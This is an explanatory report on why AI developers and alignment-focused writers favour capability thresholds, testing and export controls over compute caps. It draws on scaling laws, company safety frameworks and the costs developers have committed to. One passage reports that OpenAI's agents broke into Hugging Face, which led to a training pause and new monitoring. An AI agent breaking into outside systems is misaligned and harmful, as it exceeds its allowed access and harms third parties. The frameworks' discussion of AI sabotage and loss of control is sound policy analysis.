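# Why AI developers and alignment-first authors treat compute restriction as peripheral

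## What is compute restriction, and who treats it as secondary?

Compute restriction is any rule that limits how much computing power ("compute") someone may obtain or use for artificial intelligence (AI). Specialised chips supply this power to train AI models, run them and help improve them. The United States already restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Some researchers want a cap that applies to everyone, so that nobody builds a dangerously capable system before people know how to control it.

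Most companies that build advanced AI systems, and many writers who worry about losing control of them, have put their safety effort into alignment research (making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend), testing and safeguards against misuse. Limits on compute have a minor place in their plans, or none. One broad explanation is commercial and political. The companies earn money from larger models, and many people in the field fear that strict rules would end up benefiting the firms they were meant to restrain. The other explanation rests on their stated objections, including that limits on compute become less effective as methods improve and that rivals would gain from them.

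### Counting compute

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one arithmetic step on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to make a model, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed.

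In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of the Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a number that recurs in American policy, would take roughly 10,000 of these chips a year.

Training is the stage at which a model learns. In pre-training, a language model processes a huge amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. Developers then refine it in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers. Inference is running the finished model. A single answer uses almost no compute compared with a training run, but a popular model produces a great many answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues reported in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that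 inference took up most AI compute, and cited an estimate of 90 percent from Amazon's cloud business.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which compares ways to fund safety work, the economist Li Gan cites a leading AI company's 2026 accounts. According to those accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. A rule on research compute would therefore affect a large part of the company's compute spending, whereas a rule on chatbot traffic would miss most of it.

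Regulators care about compute largely because it predicts what a model can do. The evidence for this comes from scaling laws. For a given model design and training method, a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) falls smoothly as training compute rises. This is roughly a power law, L ≈ a / Cᵇ, where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to data. Each tenfold increase in compute divides the loss by the same factor. This regularity is part of why developers have been willing to spend so much on compute. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years.

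Loss does not directly measure capability, though. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who helped to discover the scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, regards loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he also discusses its drawbacks as a basis for limits. Particular skills improve less smoothly than loss. OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. Capability also depends on post-training, which can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, according to estimates cited by Heim and Koessler. Training compute is therefore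 a decent but rough guide to what a model can do, and it gets rougher with time because better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute.

### Why compute attracts regulators

Policymakers could try to govern AI through a few inputs: data, algorithms, skilled researchers and chips. Data and algorithms are hard to restrict because people can easily copy them. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. A free society has limited means of controlling researchers and no good way to measure them. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make them governable.

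Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one or more large data centres. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and nobody else can use it while one user occupies it. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications. Its supply chain is concentrated, with a few firms, and at some steps just one, dominating the design of advanced chips, the making of the machines that produce them, and the production itself, so a government that can influence those firms can influence everyone who depends on them for chips.

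Because of these properties, a government could control who has chips, but checking what the chips are doing is a separate technical problem. A satellite image can reveal a data centre, but not whether the machines inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

Two of the paper's lead authors, Girish Sastry and Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI when it appeared. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary for general readers by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, acknowledges the worry that this might bias the content toward developers' interests, and calls the suspicion healthy. The authorship also shows that by early 2024 people inside a leading developer had helped write the standard account of how compute governance works, including a mechanism for enforcing "compute caps" by limiting how many chips can be networked together. Ignorance of such caps therefore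 probably doesn't explain their small place in developers' plans.

### Four rules that are easy to confuse

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Strictly speaking, it does not restrict compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, but may still build it, or one a thousand times larger. President Biden's 2023 executive order attached reporting duties to a threshold of 10²⁶ operations until President Trump revoked it. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, but advise against using compute alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

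Export controls deny chips, or the equipment for making them, to buyers in particular countries. On October 7, 2022, the United States banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and tightened controls on chipmaking machinery and software. These controls restrict how many chips Chinese developers can get, but their American competitors keep every chip they own.

A training compute cap limits how much compute can be used to train any one model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system that would prevent training runs beyond a set amount of compute. The paper calls that amount a "critical compute threshold", but lawyers also use "threshold" for a number that anyone may exceed, which causes a good deal of confusion. Governments could instead cap hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation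 in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a ceiling of 5,000 trillion operations per second, enough for five H100s or sixteen A100s, which is too low for any large developer to work under.

A research compute cap limits how much compute a developer may use to make AI more capable, without restricting the rest of its business. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed one in *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would have to devote at least 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research done in the open, leaving about 5 percent for capability research. In November two members of the group proposed a simpler version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). It would cap capability research at 15 percent of a company's compute and have an outside auditor check the company's figures. They estimate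 that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway cycle in which AI models build better AI models) by about a year.

Capping the share of compute that a company uses for capability research slows that research less than the percentages suggest. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a second paper by Gan (2026), models the pace of capability research as proportional to (xK)^ε, where K is the company's total compute and x is the share that goes to capability research. With ε at one half, the value in Gan's scenario, cutting the share to a quarter of its previous level only halves the pace. Total compute also doubles every six months in that scenario. At that rate, a company that cut its share from 64 percent, the figure in Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure, to 15 percent would be back to its original amount of research compute in a little over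 a year. A percentage cap therefore delays growth in research compute, and a regulator who wanted to keep research compute down would have to keep lowering the percentage or cap the absolute amount.

Requiring companies to use compute for safety does not necessarily restrict capability development, either. If a company frees up that compute by serving fewer customers, every new capability in Gan's model still arrives on its original date.

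Since the rules do such different things, a developer can favour one and oppose another without contradicting itself. The clearest example is from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold and for wider and tighter export controls on chips bound for China, but it proposes no cap on training or research compute. The news site The Decoder reported that the law Anthropic wanted would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A journalist could fairly write that Anthropic supports regulating compute, but a reader could easily take that to mean a limit on Anthropic's own compute.

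### Whose plans, and what counts as peripheral

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. An alignment-first author is a writer whose safety plan relies mainly on solving alignment, whoever employs them. Amodei, who belongs to both groups, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower progress, chiefly because developers could spend the extra time on alignment, and dismisses earlier calls for a pause on the ground that the models of 2023 were too weak to learn much from. Other alignment-first authors work at universities or nonprofits, or on their own, and have no model to sell. Because they share the companies' priorities, they are valuable for testing whether commercial interests explain those priorities.

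Not everyone who works on AI safety is alignment-first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an international deal to slow down. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligent system. A company's staff also don't always share its position, so their views need to be read separately from its plans. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support the tools needed for "pacing", which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given capability.

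Here, a plan treats compute restriction as peripheral if it omits limits on compute, mentions them without committing anyone to one, or applies them only to others. A threshold that triggers duties does not count as a limit, because a developer that meets the duties can train as large a model as it likes. By this test, Amodei's June essay treats compute restriction as peripheral, since only people in other countries would lose compute. So does OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20 percent of the compute it had then secured to the alignment of superintelligence. The commitment was large, but it put no ceiling on the other 80 percent or on anything the company bought afterwards. The AI Futures Project's allocation rules do not treat compute restriction as peripheral.

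The test doesn't measure how strict a plan is overall. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks for legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. Companies' safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, which call for safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry's association, the Frontier Model Forum, explains that capability thresholds can be tied to risk more directly than compute can.

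The hardest case to classify is a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, which Kaplan describes. Developers would agree on common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Because scaling laws relate loss to compute, a floor under the loss works much like a cap on pre-training compute as long as training methods stay the same. When methods improve, a developer reaches the floor with less compute but must still stop there. The proposal still counts here as treating compute restriction as peripheral, since a developer could comply and buy as many chips as it wanted.

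## What do the safety plans say about compute, and what would each explanation predict?

### OpenAI's proposals in 2023

In early 2023, three years before Pachocki's proposal, OpenAI floated a limit on compute itself in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which sets out its approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company wrote that the leading developers might one day need to accept a common limit on how fast the compute used for new models could grow. It also wanted major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale.

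OpenAI cautiously suggested that developers might agree, at an unspecified later date, to slow the growth of compute without setting a maximum. With training compute doubling every six months, a rule that allowed one doubling a year would have cut three years of growth from 64-fold to eightfold. OpenAI thought slowing down at critical junctures would probably matter even if alignment didn't need the extra time, because society would need time to adapt. It considered stopping AGI forever neither possible nor desirable.

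By May 2023, the proposed limit had moved from compute to capability. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of the company's founders, suggested two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Governments could set up a joint project, or everyone could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. The three also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect any effort above a threshold of capability or compute, require audits and restrict deployment. Compute would now help identify which efforts to inspect and help the agency monitor them. Tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" towards making such an agency workable, they wrote.

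The three founders also explained why they would not simply stop. They argued that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year, that the number of groups trying is rising, and that preventing it would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. These are early forms of three objections people now raise to compute limits: that progress erodes them, that rivals would carry on, and that nobody could check compliance. But the founders raised them against stopping altogether, in a post that also proposed slowing down, so they can't be the whole reason the idea of limiting compute growth faded.

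OpenAI kept the idea of a slowdown. In September 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory "capability-based" regulation in the United States and for compatible international rules on when development should slow or stop. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, accepts that this may mean slower growth in capability, but proposes no limit on compute and gives no reason for leaving one out. The industry's usual reason, that capability is more closely tied to the danger than compute is, would explain the shift away from compute limits. So would financial self-interest, because a limit on compute growth would have constrained OpenAI's spending from the day it took effect, whereas a capability limit constrains a company only when somebody measures that it has reached the limit.

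### The companies' current frameworks

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the safety policies of twelve developers. The first common element it lists is the capability threshold. Developers test their models for signs of a dangerous ability, and a model that crosses the threshold needs better protection against theft, misuse or loss of control.

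Compute once had a small formal role in Anthropic's safety plan. Under the October 2024 edition, Anthropic reassessed its models after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. That rule only determined when to test models, and it now appears only in the changelog of the current edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). This edition took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the latest on Anthropic's list in December.

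Anthropic's policy now has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that sabotage by those systems could make a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth concerns automated research. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and AI's own contribution is a plausible cause.

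This last definition uses compute as a unit of measurement. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a given capability needs) each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold scaleup (9 × 9). Anthropic promises that once the threshold is passed, it will pursue ambitious security research, comprehensively monitor its own AI development and get outside review of its risk reports, but it does not promise to train with less compute.

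Earlier editions had a firmer rule for pausing. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 rewrite made delay depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can already make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. In other circumstances it would "strongly consider" a pause.

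Anthropic argues that a developer who stops alone lets those with the weakest protections set the pace, and loses the chance to do safety research on advanced models. This fear of rivals explains well why the policy contains no unilateral promise, but it explains the rest of the document less well. The policy has a separate column of recommendations for every frontier developer, where competitive disadvantage shouldn't matter. Anthropic asks developers there for strong arguments that their systems won't cause catastrophe, but it doesn't recommend a compute limit. The column's format may be partly responsible, since each entry pairs a capability with protections against it, and Anthropic expects the list to change. Even so, if Anthropic's only objection to compute limits was that rivals would ignore them, this column was an obvious place to say so.

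Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates the safety of a model from the decision to build a bigger one even more clearly. The April version is the newest on the company's *Frontier Safety* page. Its "critical capability levels" call for two kinds of protection. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Deployment measures, such as monitoring and safety training, prevent harm in use. The company requires adequate deployment measures before external release and, for models that can speed up AI research, before high-risk internal use, but not before "further development". It can therefore continue training while those measures are unfinished, as long as it judges the weights secure enough.

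A model reaches the top level in that framework when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI. Google DeepMind worries that unrestricted access to such a model could let someone "with adequate computational resources" reach far more dangerous capabilities in a short time. The danger depends on both the model and the compute, but the framework's safeguards cover only the model. Even at this level, Google DeepMind recommends the strongest security only if the whole field adopts it. At lower levels it weighs security against "costs to innovation", which could mean lost profits, lost public benefits or both.

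OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. It sets two danger thresholds, High and Critical, and OpenAI promises not to deploy a model past a threshold until it has built sufficient safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. Another, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the Critical threshold for self-improvement requires progress to run at five times its earlier speed for several months. By its estimate, about three years' worth of progress could occur before the threshold triggered any response. Lehane maintains that the framework obliges OpenAI to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. This does constrain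 development, but the constraint is triggered by capability and does not limit the company's total compute.

### What happened when OpenAI applied the brake

OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 is the best available case of a developer restricting its own use of compute. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model through rewards, for OpenAI's newest models intended for deployment. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. Its new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much compute as the work it monitored.

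Most of the compute that Astra stopped using went to other models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* gives the company's figures for the week after it moved Astra into higher-security environments. Compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while compute for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

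This may have been a good result for safety, since the riskiest model got less compute. Whether it slowed AI progress overall depends on what the other models were for, which the figures don't show. But they do show how much restricting one model can differ from restricting compute. A research compute cap would have counted the work that moved elsewhere, at least where its purpose was to make AI more capable.

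### Research agendas and proposals for law

Two documents by researchers inside the companies come closer to a full account of how to make advanced AI safe. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* covers misuse and misalignment, and relies on better training and oversight of models, monitoring, and control over who can use them. It assumes that capability will rise without large sudden jumps as compute and research effort grow, which would give developers time to test and adjust. The paper treats growth in compute as a background trend and doesn't propose to change it. But it deliberately covers only technical measures and leaves governance to others, so the lack of a proposed compute cap is little evidence of whether the researchers who wrote it would support one.

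*The Checklist*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic alignment researcher Sam Bowman, lists what Anthropic would have to get right for AI development to go well. One of the first tasks is to stay close to the frontier, and Bowman warns that Anthropic would lose most of its chance to contribute if it failed to find big enough compute clusters. Bowman puts this priority below the constraints of Anthropic's scaling policy. Still, Anthropic's safety work in this plan depends on having a lot of compute, so a limit on Anthropic alone would look like a limit on safety research. A limit on all developers might not, because it would slow the frontier for everyone.

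*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, proposes laws to regulate AI but no cap on training or research. It still takes compute seriously. Amodei cites scaling laws as the reason to expect extremely powerful AI within a year or two if the trend continues. His model for regulation is the US Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Mandatory outside tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A government could then block or reverse a release. Abroad, Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that shares chips and chipmaking equipment freely among its members and denies them to adversaries.

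Amodei writes that more aggressive measures may be necessary, "perhaps relatively soon", if AI systems come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes, but does not name those measures. Amodei's stated reason for waiting is that lawmakers who write rules before the risks are clear tend to target the wrong things. Amodei cites experience with Anthropic's own policy, where a rigid list of requirements could easily lead to 95 percent of the compliance effort going to items that hardly matter. This argument is about timing, and it applies to mandatory tests as much as to caps. By June 2026, Amodei considered the risks clear enough for mandatory tests.

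Some plans treat compute limits as important. *Keep the Future Human*, a proposal to keep AI below certain levels of power, includes a worked example with two caps, 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running it. The second figure equals the full speed of about 320,000 A100 chips. As a first step, the US government would ask every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses chips made there to stop training runs that might exceed the training cap. Under the plan, if a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one, the compute for both counts towards the smaller model's total. Compute used on discarded trial models doesn't count towards the total for the model that the developer keeps, so research made up of many smaller experiments could continue.

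Other writers want a slowdown and describe it in terms of scaling. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on an essay calling for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would scale "slowly and safely towards superintelligence". The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that AI companies should be open about everything except their model weights, so that outsiders could check on them. The AI Futures Project's allocation rules are another exception.

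| Plan | Does an amount of compute trigger duties? | Does the plan deny compute to others? | Does it limit the developer's own compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) | Governments would have insight into large runs | No | Possible later agreement on slower growth |
| OpenAI, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) | Yes, international inspection | No | No, the proposed limit is on capability growth |
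| Anthropic, scaling policy, version 3.4 | No (it once scheduled tests) | No | No |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | No | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, safety framework, version 3.1 | No | No | No |
| Google DeepMind's technical paper (2025) | No | No | No |
| Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) | No | No | No |
| Amodei, June 2026 essay | Yes, outside testing | Yes, export controls | No |
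| *Keep the Future Human* | The cap itself applies | The cap also covers foreign users of US-made chips | Yes, for training and for running models |

By the test set out earlier, every plan in the table except the last treats compute restriction as peripheral, but some plans are stronger evidence of preferences than others. A company's voluntary framework governs only its own models, so we wouldn't expect it to include an industry-wide cap. Amodei's essay is a better guide because it proposes rules for everyone. It already uses compute to decide whom to test and whom to deny chips, so it could have proposed a domestic cap without introducing a new concept.

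### Why stated reasons don't reveal the motive

It is tempting to read these documents, collect the reasons in them and count the most common one as the explanation. The trouble is that a company would often give the same reason whatever moved it. Bayes' rule shows how little such a statement is worth as evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(statement | motive A) / P(statement | motive B)

A company might say that "acting alone would only help less careful developers" because it sincerely fears that rivals would gain from a limit, or because it wants to protect its revenue. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company with the first motive would say this 90 percent of the time and a company with the second 80 percent of the time. The ratio is then about 1.1, so a reader who began at even odds should barely move. It's hard to think of realistic numbers that would make the statement decisive,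 since few companies would write that they oppose a safety measure because it would cost them money.

A sincere company can still be influenced by commercial interests. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a response to the 2023 text, compares OpenAI to an oil company that promises to act on climate change later and keeps drilling until then. Even if such a company were trying to be honest, its bottom line might bias it towards waiting for a final proof of crisis that never comes. The comparison is unkind, and OpenAI did later hold back some training at what it called great cost. A company that profits from believing that rivals would ignore a limit may also be right, since the profit isn't evidence either way.

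Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than words, but they also need careful interpretation. OpenAI slowed down after its own agents had attacked another company, when a firm that cared only about money would also have had reasons to tighten its security. The most useful evidence is how someone's position changes when one feature of a proposed limit changes and the rest stays the same, because the six explanations predict different responses.

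| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies profit from scaling | Developers oppose a cap even if it binds every rival, auditors can check it and it spares safety research. Authors with nothing to sell are readier to accept it. | Developers accept such a cap, or independent authors reject it just as often. |
| Industry would capture the regulator | Critics object to licences and mandatory tests as much as to caps, and mind a fixed number less than a rule that gives officials discretion. | The same critics support a powerful licensing agency. |
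| Better algorithms erode limits | Critics also doubt the lasting value of export controls, and prefer limits on capability or caps that tighten often. | They expect export controls to hold a country back for many years. |
| Limits are hard to verify | Support grows as inspection improves, and is higher for limits that are easy to count, such as numbers of chips. | Opposition stays the same once reliable checks exist. |
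| Rivals would gain | Developers reject limits on themselves alone but support limits that bind all their rivals, including foreign ones. | They reject a limit that binds everyone. |
| Alignment is the real bottleneck | Support depends on whether researchers could use the extra time, so it rises for a cap that spares safety research and begins once models are advanced enough to learn from. | They refuse such a cap at a time when they consider current models good enough for alignment research. |

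The profit and alignment-bottleneck explanations are the easiest to confuse, because under either one a developer might reject a perfectly enforced compute cap that applied to everyone. Exempting safety research from the cap helps to tell them apart, because it removes much of the alignment objection but leaves the commercial one.

The prediction about profit also has a weakness, because a market leader might support an industry-wide cap on compute for purely commercial reasons. The cap could spare each developer the expense of the race and freeze the current ranking. Commercial motives would be a less likely explanation for support from a company that is behind and needs more compute to catch up.

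Amodei's essay bears on the argument from algorithms. He credits export controls with a major part in America's lead and asks for more of them, which would make little sense if better algorithms had made compute restrictions useless. This inference isn't conclusive, because an export control succeeds if it keeps a rival behind, even while both sides improve, whereas a safety cap has to keep everyone below some level of capability, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach that level. Someone could consistently believe that export controls work and doubt that a cap would, but would then have to explain why the cap couldn't be lowered over time.

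A developer may also have several motives at once. It may be willing to accept a cap that binds its rivals too, but believe that nobody could check whether they were complying. It would then oppose every cap on offer today while sincerely supporting a universal one. A developer that claimed to support a universal cap only because it never expected to have to accept one would take the same public positions. The two developers' answers should diverge once somebody proposes a specific cap with an auditor, as Larsen and Dean did in November 2026.

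## Do companies avoid compute limits because they earn money from scaling?

Part of the commercial explanation is that developers order computing power long before they know how much of it they can sell, because data centres take a year or two to build or reserve. A developer has probably already signed the contracts for its chips by the time a law restricts how it may use them.

### Paying for compute before the customers arrive

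Amodei described the gamble to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. If Amodei assumed this would continue, he could expect $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 and order compute to match. But Anthropic would then go bankrupt if revenue reached only $800 billion, or if the trillion arrived a year late. Anthropic therefore ordered less compute than the optimistic forecast would justify, and accepted that it might not be able to meet all demand.

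Amodei put the industry's total capacity under construction in 2026 at 10 to 15 gigawatts, with each gigawatt costing $10 billion to $15 billion a year. One year's additions would therefore cost $100 billion to $225 billion a year, and he expected the additions to roughly triple annually.

Anthropic disclosed its computing commitments in October, when it filed the prospectus for its stock market listing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing and must pay much of that even if it uses less. Chip leases bring the total to as much as $750 billion. As of June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than a fortieth of what it has promised its cloud suppliers. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came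 from businesses that pay by usage, and much of its revenue comes under contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice.

Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by an independent writer on AI. The $131 billion covers little more than a quarter of Anthropic's cloud commitments, and the rest has to come from growth or new investors. Anthropic tells investors in the filing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

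Investors have already paid for a lot of that growth. On November 30, Anthropic's market value was $1.32 trillion, about sixteen times its annualised revenue of $81 billion at the end of October, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A cap on research compute would slow this work.

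Shareholders have less power at Anthropic than at most listed companies. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh their financial interests against its stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust, intended to have no financial interest in the company, that elects most of the board, and a founders' share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Investors would therefore find it very hard to vote the managers out for accepting a compute limit. But they could still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, and the company would still have to pay its cloud providers.

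### What a cap would do to profit

It seems to follow that a developer would lose money under any compute limit. For a research compute cap, that is wrong at first, and Amodei's own example shows why. He imagines a company that pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion of revenue. The other half goes to training. If K is the total compute bill and r is the share spent on research, then

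profit = 3(1 − r)K − K

With r at one half, the company makes a profit of $50 billion. Suppose a new rule limits research to 15 percent of compute. If customers buy everything the company can now offer at the old price, revenue rises to $255 billion and profit to $155 billion. If they buy no more than before, profit stays at $50 billion and the company has $35 billion of compute to spare, which it could give to safety researchers. Either way, the company is no worse off that year. Amodei told Patel that something similar happens by accident when a company underestimates demand: research gets less compute and profit rises. The AI Futures Project designed its allocation rules partly so that companies could keep earning while doing less capability research.

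Anthropic's actual accounts support this argument less than the half-and-half example does. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. A 15 percent research cap would have left about $1.8 billion for research and freed $7.9 billion, enough to more than quadruple what it spent on customers. Anthropic could not sell four times as much overnight without cutting its prices. But analysts expected its revenue to reach $21.8 billion in the fourth quarter alone, compared with $16.3 billion in the first half. Demand growing that fast would soon absorb much of the surplus, particularly if the cap came in gradually.

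Amodei says companies keep training new models because a company that only served its existing ones would eventually fall behind and lose its customers. If only one company accepted a research cap, this could happen within months. A cap on every developer would not have the same effect, because customers choose between the models on offer.

Amodei also told Patel that research has logarithmic returns, so each additional dollar buys less than the one before. If a model's capability grows with the logarithm of research compute C, then halving two rivals' research compute leaves the gap between them unchanged:

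log(C₁/2) − log(C₂/2) = log C₁ − log C₂

Both companies end up with weaker models than they would have had, but the leader keeps the same lead. They would also save money. In another of Amodei's examples, a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. The company still loses $7 billion that year because it is also spending $10 billion on training the next model. If a law limited every developer to spending $1 billion on training its next model, the company would make $2 billion instead, as long as customers kept paying the same prices.

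Even so, a company that cared only about profit might resist a universal research cap, for two reasons. First, if the law allowed every company the same percentage, the company with the most chips would get the most research compute, and companies that put an unusually large share into research would be at a disadvantage. Anthropic, whose accounts suggest a research share of about 80 percent, would lose more than a company at 50 percent. Second, the cap could reduce the company's share price. Even if Anthropic earned a dollar of revenue from every dollar of compute it freed, it would gain $7.9 billion per half-year, whereas shareholders would lose $132 billion if investors cut their estimate of the company's future value by a tenth.

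A limit on the total compute a company may use would hurt much sooner. Anthropic would have to keep paying for chips it could not use, and if the limit applied to every developer, it would struggle to find another one to take them over. Each compute contract a developer signs also makes such a limit more expensive to accept. The common limit on compute growth that OpenAI suggested in 2023 would have cost the industry much less then than it would now.

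| Limit | Effect on profit in the first months | Effect on profit later |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute cap on one developer | May rise, as more chips serve customers | Falls when rivals release better models |
| Research compute cap on all developers | May rise, unless the extra supply pushes prices down too far | Companies save on the race, but those that investors value for rapid growth lose that value |
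| Training compute cap on all developers | Little change until a planned model would exceed the cap | Rich developers lose the advantage of being able to afford the largest models |
| Cap on total compute | Falls at once for companies with long contracts | Depends on whether they can renegotiate or serve customers with fewer chips |

Profit therefore explains resistance to limits on total compute, or to limits that bind only one company, better than it explains resistance to a universal cap on research compute. Under a universal research cap, a company's motive to resist depends on how investors value growth and how the company divides its compute. The distinction matters because the most detailed domestic proposals of 2026 were research caps. If developers reject those as firmly as they would reject a limit on total compute, either they are thinking mainly of their companies' long-term value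 or profit isn't their main reason.

### The price of Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. He said no safety incident had forced the delay. The company would also wait 14 days after training any new frontier model before using it to improve later ones, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

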